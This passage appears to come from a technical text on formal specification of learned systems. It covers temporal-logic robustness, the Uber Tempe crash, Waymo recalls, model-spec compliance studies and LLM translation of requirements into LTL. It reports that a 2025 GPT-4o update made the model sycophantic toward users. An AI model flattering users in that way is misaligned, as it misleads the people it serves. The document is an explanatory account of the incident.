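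Rounding is a smaller problem. Suppose a complaint arrives at 0.1 s, the reply comes at 3.9 s, and the deadline is 3 s. A clock that rounds down records 0 and 3, which looks on time, while one that rounds to the nearest second records 0 and 4, which is late. Henzinger proves that, for bounded response with a whole-number deadline, at least one way of rounding always shows a late response as late. A proof that covers every way of rounding therefore holds in continuous time, but one clock's log can still make a response look on time when it is up to one tick late.

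### Robustness: by how much a rule holds

True or false is a crude verdict on a car that missed its gap by a centimetre. Robustness replaces it with a number. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed such numbers for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

- x ≥ c has the value x − c, and x < c has the value c − x.
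- ¬φ has the value of φ with its sign reversed.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two values, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- F[a,b] φ has the largest value of φ in the interval, and G[a,b] φ the smallest.

A positive result means that the formula holds, and a negative one that it fails. An implication φ → ψ is the same as ¬φ ∨ ψ, so its value is the larger of −φ and ψ. For the gap rule, the value at each second is therefore the larger of two numbers: the current gap minus 10, and the largest gap within the deadline minus 15. Suppose the gap, measured once a second, is 18, 9, 11, 14, 16, 17, 17 and 17 m:

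| Second | Gap | Gap − 10 | Largest gap within 3 s, − 15 | Value, 3 s deadline | Value, 2 s deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 1 | **1** | **−1** |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 to 7 | 17 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The outer G takes the smallest value, so the robustness is +1 m. With a 2 s deadline, the window that opens at second 1 contains only 9, 11 and 14 m. The largest of these is 1 m short of 15, so the robustness drops to −1 m.

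The size of the number is a margin for error in the readings. If every reading were off by less than 1 m in either direction, a rule with a value of +1 m would still hold, and a rule with a value of −1 m would still fail.

It doesn't measure spare time. In the 3 s version, the gap reached 15 m at the last permitted second, so the run had a metre to spare but no time. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler give measures of distance in time as well as in space. They also compute how sensitive the result is to numbers in the formula, which helps anyone who has to defend a choice of d.

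A high score can also come from a run that never tests the rule. A car that stays exactly 12 m behind the one ahead scores +2 m, better than the car in the table, though its gap never reaches 15 m. The score also depends on the choice of units. The docking formula combines a distance with a speed, so its robustness is the smaller of a number in metres and a number in metres per second. Switching the distances to centimetres changes the relative weight of the two by a factor of a hundred. Engineers usually rescale each quantity first, but they then have to justify the scaling factors.

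Robustness is most useful in a search for failures, because it guides the search toward them. In *Finding Needles in Haystack*, Maqbool and Roßmann (2023) looked for dangerous situations for a learned system that drives in traffic jams. In one scenario, another car cuts in from the left, and the search varies that car's starting position, its relative speed and when it cuts in. Their formula for danger is that the time to collision falls below one second at some point. A pass-or-fail test would treat 1.1 seconds the same as 5 seconds, but robustness ranks 1.1 seconds as much closer to the danger threshold.

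They first ran 64 simulations spread evenly over the possible values, then six rounds of ten that an optimiser chose using the results so far. They gave every dangerous scenario the same score because they wanted a wide range of them, not just the worst. They then used the results to build a probability distribution that can generate any number of further cases.

### What happens between samples

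The table gives the gap only once per second, and the rule may fail between readings. Suppose the gap can change by up to 10 m per second. It could have fallen from 18 m to 10 m by 0.8 s and reached 9 m at second 1. It could then have stayed at 14 m until 3.8 s, passed 15 m at 3.9 s and reached 16 m at second 4. The delay would be 3.1 s, which violates the rule even though the robustness computed from the readings is +1 m. A trigger can also occur entirely between readings. For example, the gap could have dipped to 7.5 m and recovered between the readings of 11 m and 14 m.

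Faster sampling reduces the problem, and a limit on how fast the signal changes lets us calculate by how much. For a simple rule such as "the gap is always at least 10 m", a signal that changes by at most r metres per second can fall at most rs/2 below the lower of two neighbouring readings taken s seconds apart. If r is 10, readings every second need a margin of 5 m, and readings every tenth of a second need 0.5 m. *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas) extends this idea to formulas with deadlines. If the signal meets certain conditions on how it changes, and the sampled version satisfies the formula robustly enough, the continuous signal satisfies it too.

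Those conditions need checking in each case. For example, when another car cuts in, the gap to the car ahead changes instantly, so no limit on its rate of change holds when it matters most.

### Deadlines with a probability

Some systems can't promise to meet any useful deadline every time. The refund agent chooses its words partly at random and the payment system sometimes goes down, so there is always some chance of a late reply. The absolute rule is then false, and it stays false however rare the late replies become. The usual remedy is to require the response in time with probability at least p:

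G(trigger → P≥p (F[0,d] response))

From every state where the trigger is true, the chance of a response within d must be at least p. The notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), one of the logics that Dantas and colleagues allow for safety properties of agents. A learned controller needs a probabilistic requirement if its outputs are random, or if disturbances such as sensor errors are occasionally too large for any worst-case deadline to be practical. If the controller is deterministic and every disturbance has a known limit, a proof can cover the worst case instead.

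The formula above applies the probability bound to each trigger separately. Moving P outside G, as in P≥p G(trigger → F[0,d] response), requires a probability of at least p that no response in the entire run is late, which is much harder to satisfy. If each reply is on time with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred replies are all on time is 37%.

A requirement on the average over triggers is weaker than either formula. Suppose an agent answers every English complaint on time but only half of those in Portuguese, and 2% of complaints are in Portuguese. It meets the deadline for 99% of complaints. But it fails the PCTL formula with p = 0.99, provided the state records the language, because a Portuguese complaint has only a 50% chance of a timely reply.

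Adding a probability makes a deadline harder to refute. One late reply violates the absolute rule but is compatible with any p below 1, so testers need many runs and some statistics. If n independent runs all meet the deadline, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of meeting it is at least p when pⁿ ≤ 0.05. That takes 299 runs for p = 0.99 and 2,995 for p = 0.999. By the same calculation, the docking network that succeeded in all 4,000 simulations has a success rate of at least 99.92%, with 95% confidence, for starting points drawn the way the simulator drew them. The rate could be lower in real missions if they start from harder positions more often.

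## Where requirements in ordinary language fail for learned components

Every formula depends on its atomic propositions, and something has to decide at each step which of them are true. For the docking craft, a calculation from its position is enough. For the refund agent, the payment system records every refund. But no calculation or database can settle whether the shape ahead of a car is a pedestrian, or whether "fine, whatever" means that a customer agrees. Usually a neural network trained on labelled images classifies the shape, and a person or another language model interprets the customer's reply.

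A procedure L turns raw observations o₀, o₁, o₂, … (such as camera images or chat messages) into sets of true propositions. A monitor then checks the trace L(o₀), L(o₁), L(o₂), … against a formula, so changing L can change the verdict even if the run and the formula stay the same. If L is a trained network, its training data partly determines what the specification means.

Requirements in ordinary language fail for learned components in at least four ways. They may use words that can be tested only against labelled examples or another model's judgement. They may leave cases out, and training then determines what the component does in those cases. They may omit timing. And developers may measure an outcome when they wanted a particular procedure.

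### Words without a test

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

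| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
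| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions, so it kept predicting that a woman walking steadily across the road was standing still.

Suppose the car had been subject to the rule "whenever a pedestrian is in the road ahead, the car brakes hard within one second":

G(pedestrian → F[0,1] hard braking)

Whether the car violated the rule depends on what "pedestrian" means, although the formula is the same either way. If it means a person on foot, the car violated the rule seconds before the impact. If it means whatever the car's software classifies as a pedestrian, the trigger was never true, so the car satisfied the rule until the impact.

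Everyone could agree afterwards that she was a pedestrian, but the words in guidelines for language models are often harder to apply. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave the whole document to three models from different companies and asked them whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

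Any two of these judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. That is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who flagged responses at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. The actual average, 72%, covers only 42% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. (This is the statistic called Fleiss' kappa, here 0.42.)

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote a detailed one that left both out. o3 graded the response as compliant with the spec because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude graded it as a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it omitted two well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text, not to oversights. The scenarios were difficult by design and the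 comparison covers only models, so people might agree more often, especially on everyday requests.

### What the requirement leaves out

A programmer who writes "if the object is a pedestrian, slow down" soon has to decide what the car does otherwise, and can ask whoever wrote the requirement. Training a network includes no such step. The network produces an output for every input, and where the requirement doesn't specify that output, the training data and the reward determine it.

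Customer service rules often leave out their exceptions. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example, the rule "when a customer is upset, empathize before discussing a solution". Experienced staff may know that repeated empathy infuriates a customer who only wants to hear the refund amount, but nobody has written that down, so an agent following the rule has to guess when it stops applying.

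Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, including versions in which the user clearly favours one side. Filtering left more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and another model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed substantially in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000.

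Models from different companies may differ because their guidelines differ. The five OpenAI models in the study are more informative, since OpenAI trains all of them to follow the same spec. In one scenario, a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools. All five refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. The judges passed every response, so the spec allowed both kinds of refusal, and training produced different ones in different models.

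Sometimes two rules conflict and the text doesn't specify which takes priority. The Model Spec includes a rule to assume that users have good intentions and another that restricts dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone who wants to cause harm, a model may violate the restriction by helping or the rule about good intentions by refusing.

To find such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues looked for scenarios in which all five OpenAI models failed the compliance check. They reasoned that if five very different responses all fail, there may be no acceptable response. By majority vote of the three judges, all five models failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those where the five disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7% in the group with the least disagreement and 9.7% in the group with the most.

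Disagreement is therefore useful for finding passages worth rereading, but it doesn't measure how many contradictions the spec contains. The 9.7% becomes 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail a response. Five models from one company can also share a fault unrelated to the text.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that when written rules don't settle a case, the outcome depends on the annotators who rank model outputs and the training algorithms that learn from those rankings. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a longer list of principles can't fully solve this problem, because someone has to choose which principle takes precedence in each conflict. This seems right for open-ended conversation, but in a narrow task, such as issuing refunds, a team may well be able to list the conflicts that matter.

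Another response is to rely less on rules. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes rules as predictable and easy to evaluate, but contrasts them with judgement, which can adapt to new situations. Good judgement would handle many cases that the rules omit. But the only way to check whether a model used good judgement is to apply someone else's, so this approach replaces a missing rule with a term that has no defined test.

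Programmers don't always ask either. Uber's software predicted where an object would go partly from a typical goal for its type, such as driving along a lane. It had no such goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers, the operators reported encountering them, and the test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company knew about the hazard but left it out of the design, so model training didn't cause the omission.

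A recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, shows how a gap can stay hidden until another part of the system changes. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety. The cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out. They were also supposed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. For a car stopped near a school bus, the two amount roughly to:

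G(arm out → stopped)

G(impeding → F[0,d] moving)

If the arm stays out for longer than d while the car counts as impeding the bus, no behaviour satisfies both. The feature for priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus now calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The release had changed L so that "impeding" became true in situations where it used to be false.

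Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. Its fix gave priority to staying stopped, which turns the second formula into G(impeding → F[0,d] (moving ∨ arm out)). Software that checks formulas for contradictions could have found the original conflict, but only if someone had written down both rules and tested the case of a bus with its arm out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another case that may have involved a wrong priority between two hazards. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo says the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in the required behaviour, and the second a fault in perception.

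### Unstated timing

The rule "stop for a school bus that is loading children" doesn't specify when loading begins or ends, though most people would accept it as clear. In an information request to Waymo, NHTSA had to define the behaviour in question in four ways: passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, one that is loading or unloading, one that is finishing, or one that has its stop arm out. A car that passes just as the arm starts to move meets the first definition, even if a human driver would have had no time to stop.

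It can be just as unclear when the duty ends. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of two Waymo recalls in November 2026 covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The rule "stay stopped until the officer waves you on" is an "until" formula whose release event is a gesture, so a car that misreads the gesture can leave too early.

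In the Uber crash, the missing number was a deadline for a human. Uber required the operator to take control in an emergency, and to keep hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake so as to do it fast. The operator was watching a television show on a phone. As an untimed formula, the requirement is:

G(emergency → F operator in control)

The operator satisfied the formula by starting to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The software had recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but gave no alert until one second later. Adding a one-second deadline makes the formula false. Setting a deadline short enough to matter would have raised the question of how an operator could meet it without an alert.

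Uber did specify a delay for the software. After detecting an emergency, the car held back its planned braking for one second to avoid reacting violently to false alarms, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It would then brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would still prevent the collision.

The definition of an emergency made that condition very hard to meet. The software declared an emergency when preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, and these were also the car's limits. A car that already needs to exceed its limits will need to brake even harder a second later. Unless the hazard moved away or the car found a way around it, the software could never brake hard in an emergency. Each rule looks reasonable on its own, and the problem appears only when someone traces the events second by second.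 After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when it could only make a collision less severe.

### A measured outcome in place of the procedure

Many requirements describe how to do a task, while tests and rewards usually measure the result. For example, the refund agent might request and receive approval before issuing a refund in one run, and after issuing it in a second. Both runs end with one refund and one approval on file, so a test that checks only the final records passes both. Only the second run violates the formula (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund.

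Training widens this gap because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well. For example, some spacecraft networks came to rely on their safety filter.

Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the language model more sycophantic (too ready to flatter users and agree with them), which contradicted OpenAI's own spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals in training. The measured feedback had replaced the behaviour described in the spec as the target of training, although OpenAI's explanation doesn't identify exactly which signals caused the problem.

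Writing the procedure down doesn't always help, because judges can then enforce the text even when doing so defeats its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models against guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model generated 20 prompts for each of 118 statements in the guidelines, and other models judged whether the responses complied. Under one OpenAI statement, models should try to prevent imminent harm, but also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When some models responded to an emergency with instructions for CPR, which could have saved the person's life, the judges marked the responses as non-compliant. If a developer used those verdicts as a reward, training would push models towards disclaimers and away from first aid.

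### The argument that formalising doesn't help

Temporal logic deals well with missing timing and with outcomes that stand in for procedures. A bounded STL operator is incomplete without its numbers, and "until" puts events in order. It also helps with some gaps, since a solver can find two rules that conflict. The case against formalising is strongest for words without a test:

1. People can check whether a component meets a requirement only if they can test the requirement's terms independently of the component.
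2. Some terms of perception and conversation have no independent test.
3. Translating a sentence into temporal logic turns its terms into atomic propositions and leaves their meaning as it was.
4. So for requirements with such terms, translation doesn't remove the problem.

The claim about translation is hard to dispute, because a verifier treats "pedestrian" as a symbol, and its proofs would be equally valid if the symbol stood for something else.

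The Uber crash shows why the test has to be independent. If the car's own classifier decides who is a pedestrian, the requirement only tests whether the car is consistent with itself. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately measured this kind of consistency by having each model judge its own responses against its developer's guidelines. The models from Anthropic complied in about 82% of cases, those from OpenAI in 76% and those from Google in 64%. Ahmed and colleagues rightly present this consistency as a minimum that any developer should meet, because a low score reveals a problem, but a high score could mean that the model misreads the guidelines in the same way when it writes and when it judges.

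Judges can also be more or less independent. When Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of judges from three companies, the scores barely changed, so self-judging doesn't seem to have inflated them much. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends judges from different companies because models from the same family share biases. In its method, the judges apply written definitions to real conversations, and disagreement between them is treated as a sign that a definition needs work. This won't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, such as the same wrong idea of what counts as agreement from a customer.

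There is good reason to think that some terms have no independent test. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that developers traditionally turn to machine learning when they have examples of the right output but no general algorithm for computing it. If anyone could write a program that reliably recognised pedestrians from a definition, cars would use it instead of a trained network.

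But this shows only that there is no program to test the term. People can still judge whether it applies, as the NTSB's investigators did when they identified a pedestrian without needing Uber's classifier. The argument works against proofs, which must cover every possible input and therefore need a definition that applies to all of them. In testing, a person can label the cases one at a time, so the argument has some force only for words like "objective" or "factual", where careful readers can disagree about a single case.

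### Using the dataset as the specification

One reply is that labelled examples are a perfectly good definition. If a million photographs carry the label "pedestrian", a pedestrian is whatever resembles them. Verification researchers already use a version of this idea. A network f is robust around an example x̂ if small changes to the input make only small changes to the output:

for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

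Here ‖·‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small numbers the engineer picks. The property is precise, and several tools can check it. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so specifications usually cover a small region around each training example.

An image of a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road is probably not within a tiny pixel-by-pixel distance ε of any training photograph, in which case the specification allows the network to give any output for it. A larger ε would cover more images, but at some point the region around a picture of a pedestrian would include pictures without one. Robustness also doesn't require the output to be correct. A network is robust even if it confidently calls a pedestrian a vehicle, as long as it keeps doing so when the image changes slightly.

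In a standard test problem, by contrast, a network advises aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Its five inputs are measurements such as distances, angles and speeds. The system's designers wrote nine properties for it, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Each input condition in this property is a range of numbers, so the property covers all situations of that kind, including those that appear in no dataset.

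A dataset still helps show what people mean. Borderline examples, such as a person on a scooter or a customer who says "I suppose so", force the authors to make decisions they would otherwise leave to the annotators. But those decisions apply only to the examples in the dataset.

### Requirements about the world, not the car's perception

Another reply is to write requirements about what is really there. "Pedestrian" would mean a person on foot, whatever the classifier's output. This gives the right verdict on the Uber crash, but the car can't monitor the rule while driving, because it has access only to what it perceives. Engineers can deal with this by splitting the requirement in two:

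G(person → F[0,a] detected)

G(detected → F[0,b] braking)

Together, the detection and braking requirements guarantee that the car brakes within a + b seconds of a person appearing in the road ahead. The braking requirement uses only signals inside the car, so a monitor can check it and a verifier might prove it. The detection requirement still contains the word "person", which has no test, so engineers have to check it on labelled recordings. Splitting the requirement at least shows where the fault was in the Uber crash, since the detection requirement failed while the braking requirement held trivially because the car never detected a pedestrian.

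After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified the woman when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. A test like this is possible because people know what the recording shows. But it covers only one recording, which Uber's engineers had strong reason to study closely.

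In simulation, the true state is always available because the simulator places every pedestrian. However, the simulator's developers also decide what pedestrians look like and where they cross. Tests in a simulator with no jaywalkers would not have revealed the hazard that Uber's design missed.

The reply works best when an instrument can measure the true state. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the line. The images are as messy as a street scene, but surveying equipment can measure both quantities without the network. Whether a term has a test depends on what the network outputs, not on how complicated its input is.

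Choosing a different word can sometimes make a requirement easier to check. "Don't hit any solid object" needs no definition of a pedestrian, and sensors that measure distance can often detect whether something solid is in the way. The drawback is false alarms, which Uber had delayed its braking to avoid. After dropping the delay and making other changes, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

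### Limits on where the system operates

If a requirement fails in certain conditions, the developer can keep the system out of them. The permitted conditions are called the operational design domain. Uber's software ran only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The crash happened within all of these limits, on a dry road with street lighting. Restricting the domain helps only with hazards that someone has thought of, and people cross ordinary city streets wherever they like.

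It also matters whether the boundary has a test. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Perception had worked, but the required response was wrong, because the car should have stopped. While it developed a permanent fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. The cars can obey this restriction without recognising a flood, but because it is based on flood risk, it can miss a flood caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

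In the construction-zone recalls, the boundary depended on perception. After the incidents in the spring, Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be inside one, and on 25 June it began to resume freeway trips. It also improved its handling of planned construction. Yet Rivers reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

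The car can follow the rule "Stay out of closed lanes" only if it recognises a closed lane, which it had failed to do. It can follow "Stay off freeways" using only a map, but that rule also excludes all the freeway trips on which nothing would have gone wrong.

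## From an English requirement to a formula

Most requirements start as English sentences, and translating them into temporal logic by hand is slow and error-prone, even for experts. Engineers can avoid writing formulas from scratch by using catalogues of ready-made formulas or restricted forms of English that a program can translate. More recently, researchers have tried using language models to do the whole translation.

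### Patterns and structured English

In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a catalogue of specification patterns after noticing that specifications from very different fields repeat the same few forms. "Absence" means something never happens, "response" means one event is always followed by another, and "precedence" means one event happens only after another. The engineer chooses a pattern and a scope, the part of the trace where the pattern applies, then looks up the formula and fills in the propositions. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1999 study as showing that a limited set of patterns covers over 90% of real requirements.

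The repaired refund rule, (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund, is the precedence pattern applied to the whole trace. An engineer who looked up the pattern would have avoided the faulty first version.

Scopes are harder to get right than patterns. Suppose the refund agent must not issue refunds during a dispute. The catalogue has two scopes that seem to fit, "between" and "after … until":

G((dispute ∧ ¬settled ∧ F settled) → (¬refund U settled))

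G((dispute ∧ ¬settled) → ((¬refund U settled) ∨ G ¬refund))

The "between" and "after … until" formulas differ only if a dispute is never settled, in which case "between" allows refunds during the dispute and "after … until" forbids them. With "between", a monitor can't report a refund made during a dispute until the dispute is settled, because only then does the refund become a violation.

Konrad and Cheng extended the patterns to real time in 2005, so that "a reply follows each complaint" could become "a reply follows each complaint within 60 minutes". In 2015, Autili and colleagues combined the untimed and timed patterns in one structured English grammar. Structured English has a fixed set of sentence forms, each with exactly one translation into logic. An engineer can write a sentence like "after a dispute opens and until it is settled, no refund occurs", and a program produces the formula.

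The engineer still has to learn what each form means. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, count this training as a drawback of structured languages. The sentences look like ordinary English, so an engineer can easily assume they have their ordinary meaning.

### FRETish and the autopilot that must pull up

FRETish is the structured English of FRET, a free requirements tool from NASA. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) used it on aerospace problems that Lockheed Martin published to test formal methods. In one problem, an autopilot keeps an aircraft away from hazards. The first requirement for this autopilot is roughly that exceeding the sensor limits shall latch a pull-up, provided the pilot is not in control, the system is supported and nothing has failed.

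A FRETish sentence has up to six fields. The right-hand column follows a translation that Mendoza and colleagues consider plausible:

| Field | What it specifies | Pull-up requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the requirement applies | while not in standby, supported and without failure |
| Condition | What triggers the response | upon limit |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | the autopilot |
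| Shall | That this is an obligation | shall |
| Timing | When the response must come | at the next point |
| Response | What must then be true | pullup |

A FRETish requirement needs only a component, the word "shall" and a response. The form of the formula depends on the scope, condition and timing. In 2020, FRETish offered 8, 2 and 7 options for these, or 112 combinations. Mavridou and colleagues needed only seven of the combinations for the Lockheed Martin requirements. The most common was the simplest, "the component shall always satisfy R". Another, for a response that must persist after a trigger within a mode, produces a formula over a dozen lines long.

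The condition can begin with "upon" or "whenever". "Upon" is an edge trigger and "whenever" a level trigger. Let alarm stand for ¬standby ∧ support ∧ ¬fail ∧ limit. Leaving aside what happens if the mode ends before the next step, "whenever" gives:

G(alarm → X pullup)

"Upon" gives:

(alarm → X pullup) ∧ G((¬alarm ∧ X alarm) → X X pullup)

The part before ∧ covers an alarm that is already on when the trace begins. The rest requires a pull-up one step after each moment when the alarm comes on. Here is a trace on which the formulas disagree:

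| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| pullup | no | no | yes | no | no |

The alarm comes on at step 1 and the pull-up follows at step 2, so the trace satisfies the "upon" formula. It violates the "whenever" formula because the alarm is still on at step 2 and no pull-up follows at step 3. An aircraft that pulls up for one step and then resumes its course towards a mountain would meet the "upon" requirement.

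Neither formula captures the word "latch", which normally means that the pull-up stays on until something resets it. Under the "whenever" formula, the pull-up can stop one step after the alarm does. G(alarm → X G pullup) would keep it on forever, and a version that allows a reset needs a reset event, which the English sentence doesn't mention. Mendoza and colleagues point out that "latch" doesn't specify when the pull-up starts or how long it lasts. They asked three experts to list every reasonable reading of requirements from the Lockheed Martin set, and some requirements had as many as 20.

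NASA slides on the same problem give another version, in which the autopilot "shall always satisfy if sensorLimits & autopilot then pullup". This version requires the pull-up in the same step as the alarm, not the next one.

The roundabout wording, "always satisfy if … then", probably comes from how conditions worked in FRETish in 2020. Mavridou and colleagues encountered the problem in a requirement for an autopilot mode called roll hold. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot must set its target to 30 degrees in the same direction. Their first version began with "If", which in FRETish meant "when this becomes true". FRET's simulator showed that when the condition held for two steps, this version required the response only at the first. They then moved the condition into the response, as "shall always satisfy (condition ⇒ target)", which applies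 at every step. Finally, they made roll hold the scope and required the response immediately on entering it, which is what the original requirement meant by "at the time of" engagement.

### Asking a language model

To translate a requirement, a language model has to choose the atomic propositions and combine them into a formula. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*.

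Propositions should be small enough to expose the logic of the sentence. Danso and colleagues give the example of a statement that Mary will neither join the team nor play the flute, which should become ¬p ∧ ¬q, with p for joining and q for playing. With short prompts, several models turned the whole sentence into a single proposition, which has no logical structure for a verifier to use. Detailed instructions made this much rarer.

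Newcomb and Ochoa found a less obvious mistake. Models sometimes created separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" instead of using one proposition and its negation. A verifier treats the two as independent, so it also checks traces in which the connection both succeeds and fails.

To score a formula φ, researchers usually compare it with a reference formula ψ written by an expert. A model checker, a program that searches for traces with a given property, looks for one that satisfies:

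(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

If no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other, the formulas are equivalent, even if they look different. For the two versions of the refund rule, the checker would find a trace with no approval and no refund, which only the repaired version allows. Both formulas must use the same propositions, because the checker treats "approved" and "permission_given" as different propositions even when they mean the same thing. Danso and colleagues therefore gave the models the propositions to use in their main test.

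That test used 306 sentences from a benchmark of tricky cases and 141 from textbooks and similar sources. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic translated them with three kinds of prompt:

- A minimal prompt described the task briefly.
- A detailed prompt added the grammar of LTL, definitions of the operators and examples.
- A Python prompt asked for the formula as nested Python objects, along the lines of Always(Implies(complaint, Eventually(reply))).

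On average, only 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. Another 10% or so were strictly weaker, so they allowed behaviour that the requirement forbids, and about 7% were strictly stronger. The Python prompt helped most, raising equivalence above 61% for the best models. The best combination of model and prompting method reached 72%. Danso and colleagues suggest that the Python prompt helps because the models have seen a lot of Python and because the nested structure makes operators harder to misuse.

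The main error was putting an operator in the wrong place, so that it applied to too much or too little of the formula. Moving one bracket is enough to ruin the complaint rule:

G(complaint → F reply)

(G complaint) → F reply

The second formula means that if there is a complaint at every step, a reply eventually comes. An agent that never replies satisfies it if at least one step has no complaint.

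### Accuracy with newer models

The models in that main test date from 2025 or earlier. Danso and colleagues repeated part of the work with Claude 4.5, using 56 of the tricky sentences and 56 security requirements, such as those on logins and access rights. When given the propositions, the model matched the reference for 46% to 54% of the tricky sentences and 37.5% to 59.4% of the security requirements, depending on the prompting method.

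The security scores may be too high because Danso and colleagues exclude formulas that are malformed or use the wrong propositions. The scores are all multiples of 1/32 (59.4% is 19 out of 32), which suggests that only 32 of the 56 requirements were scored. If the other 24 counted as failures, the best score would be 34%.

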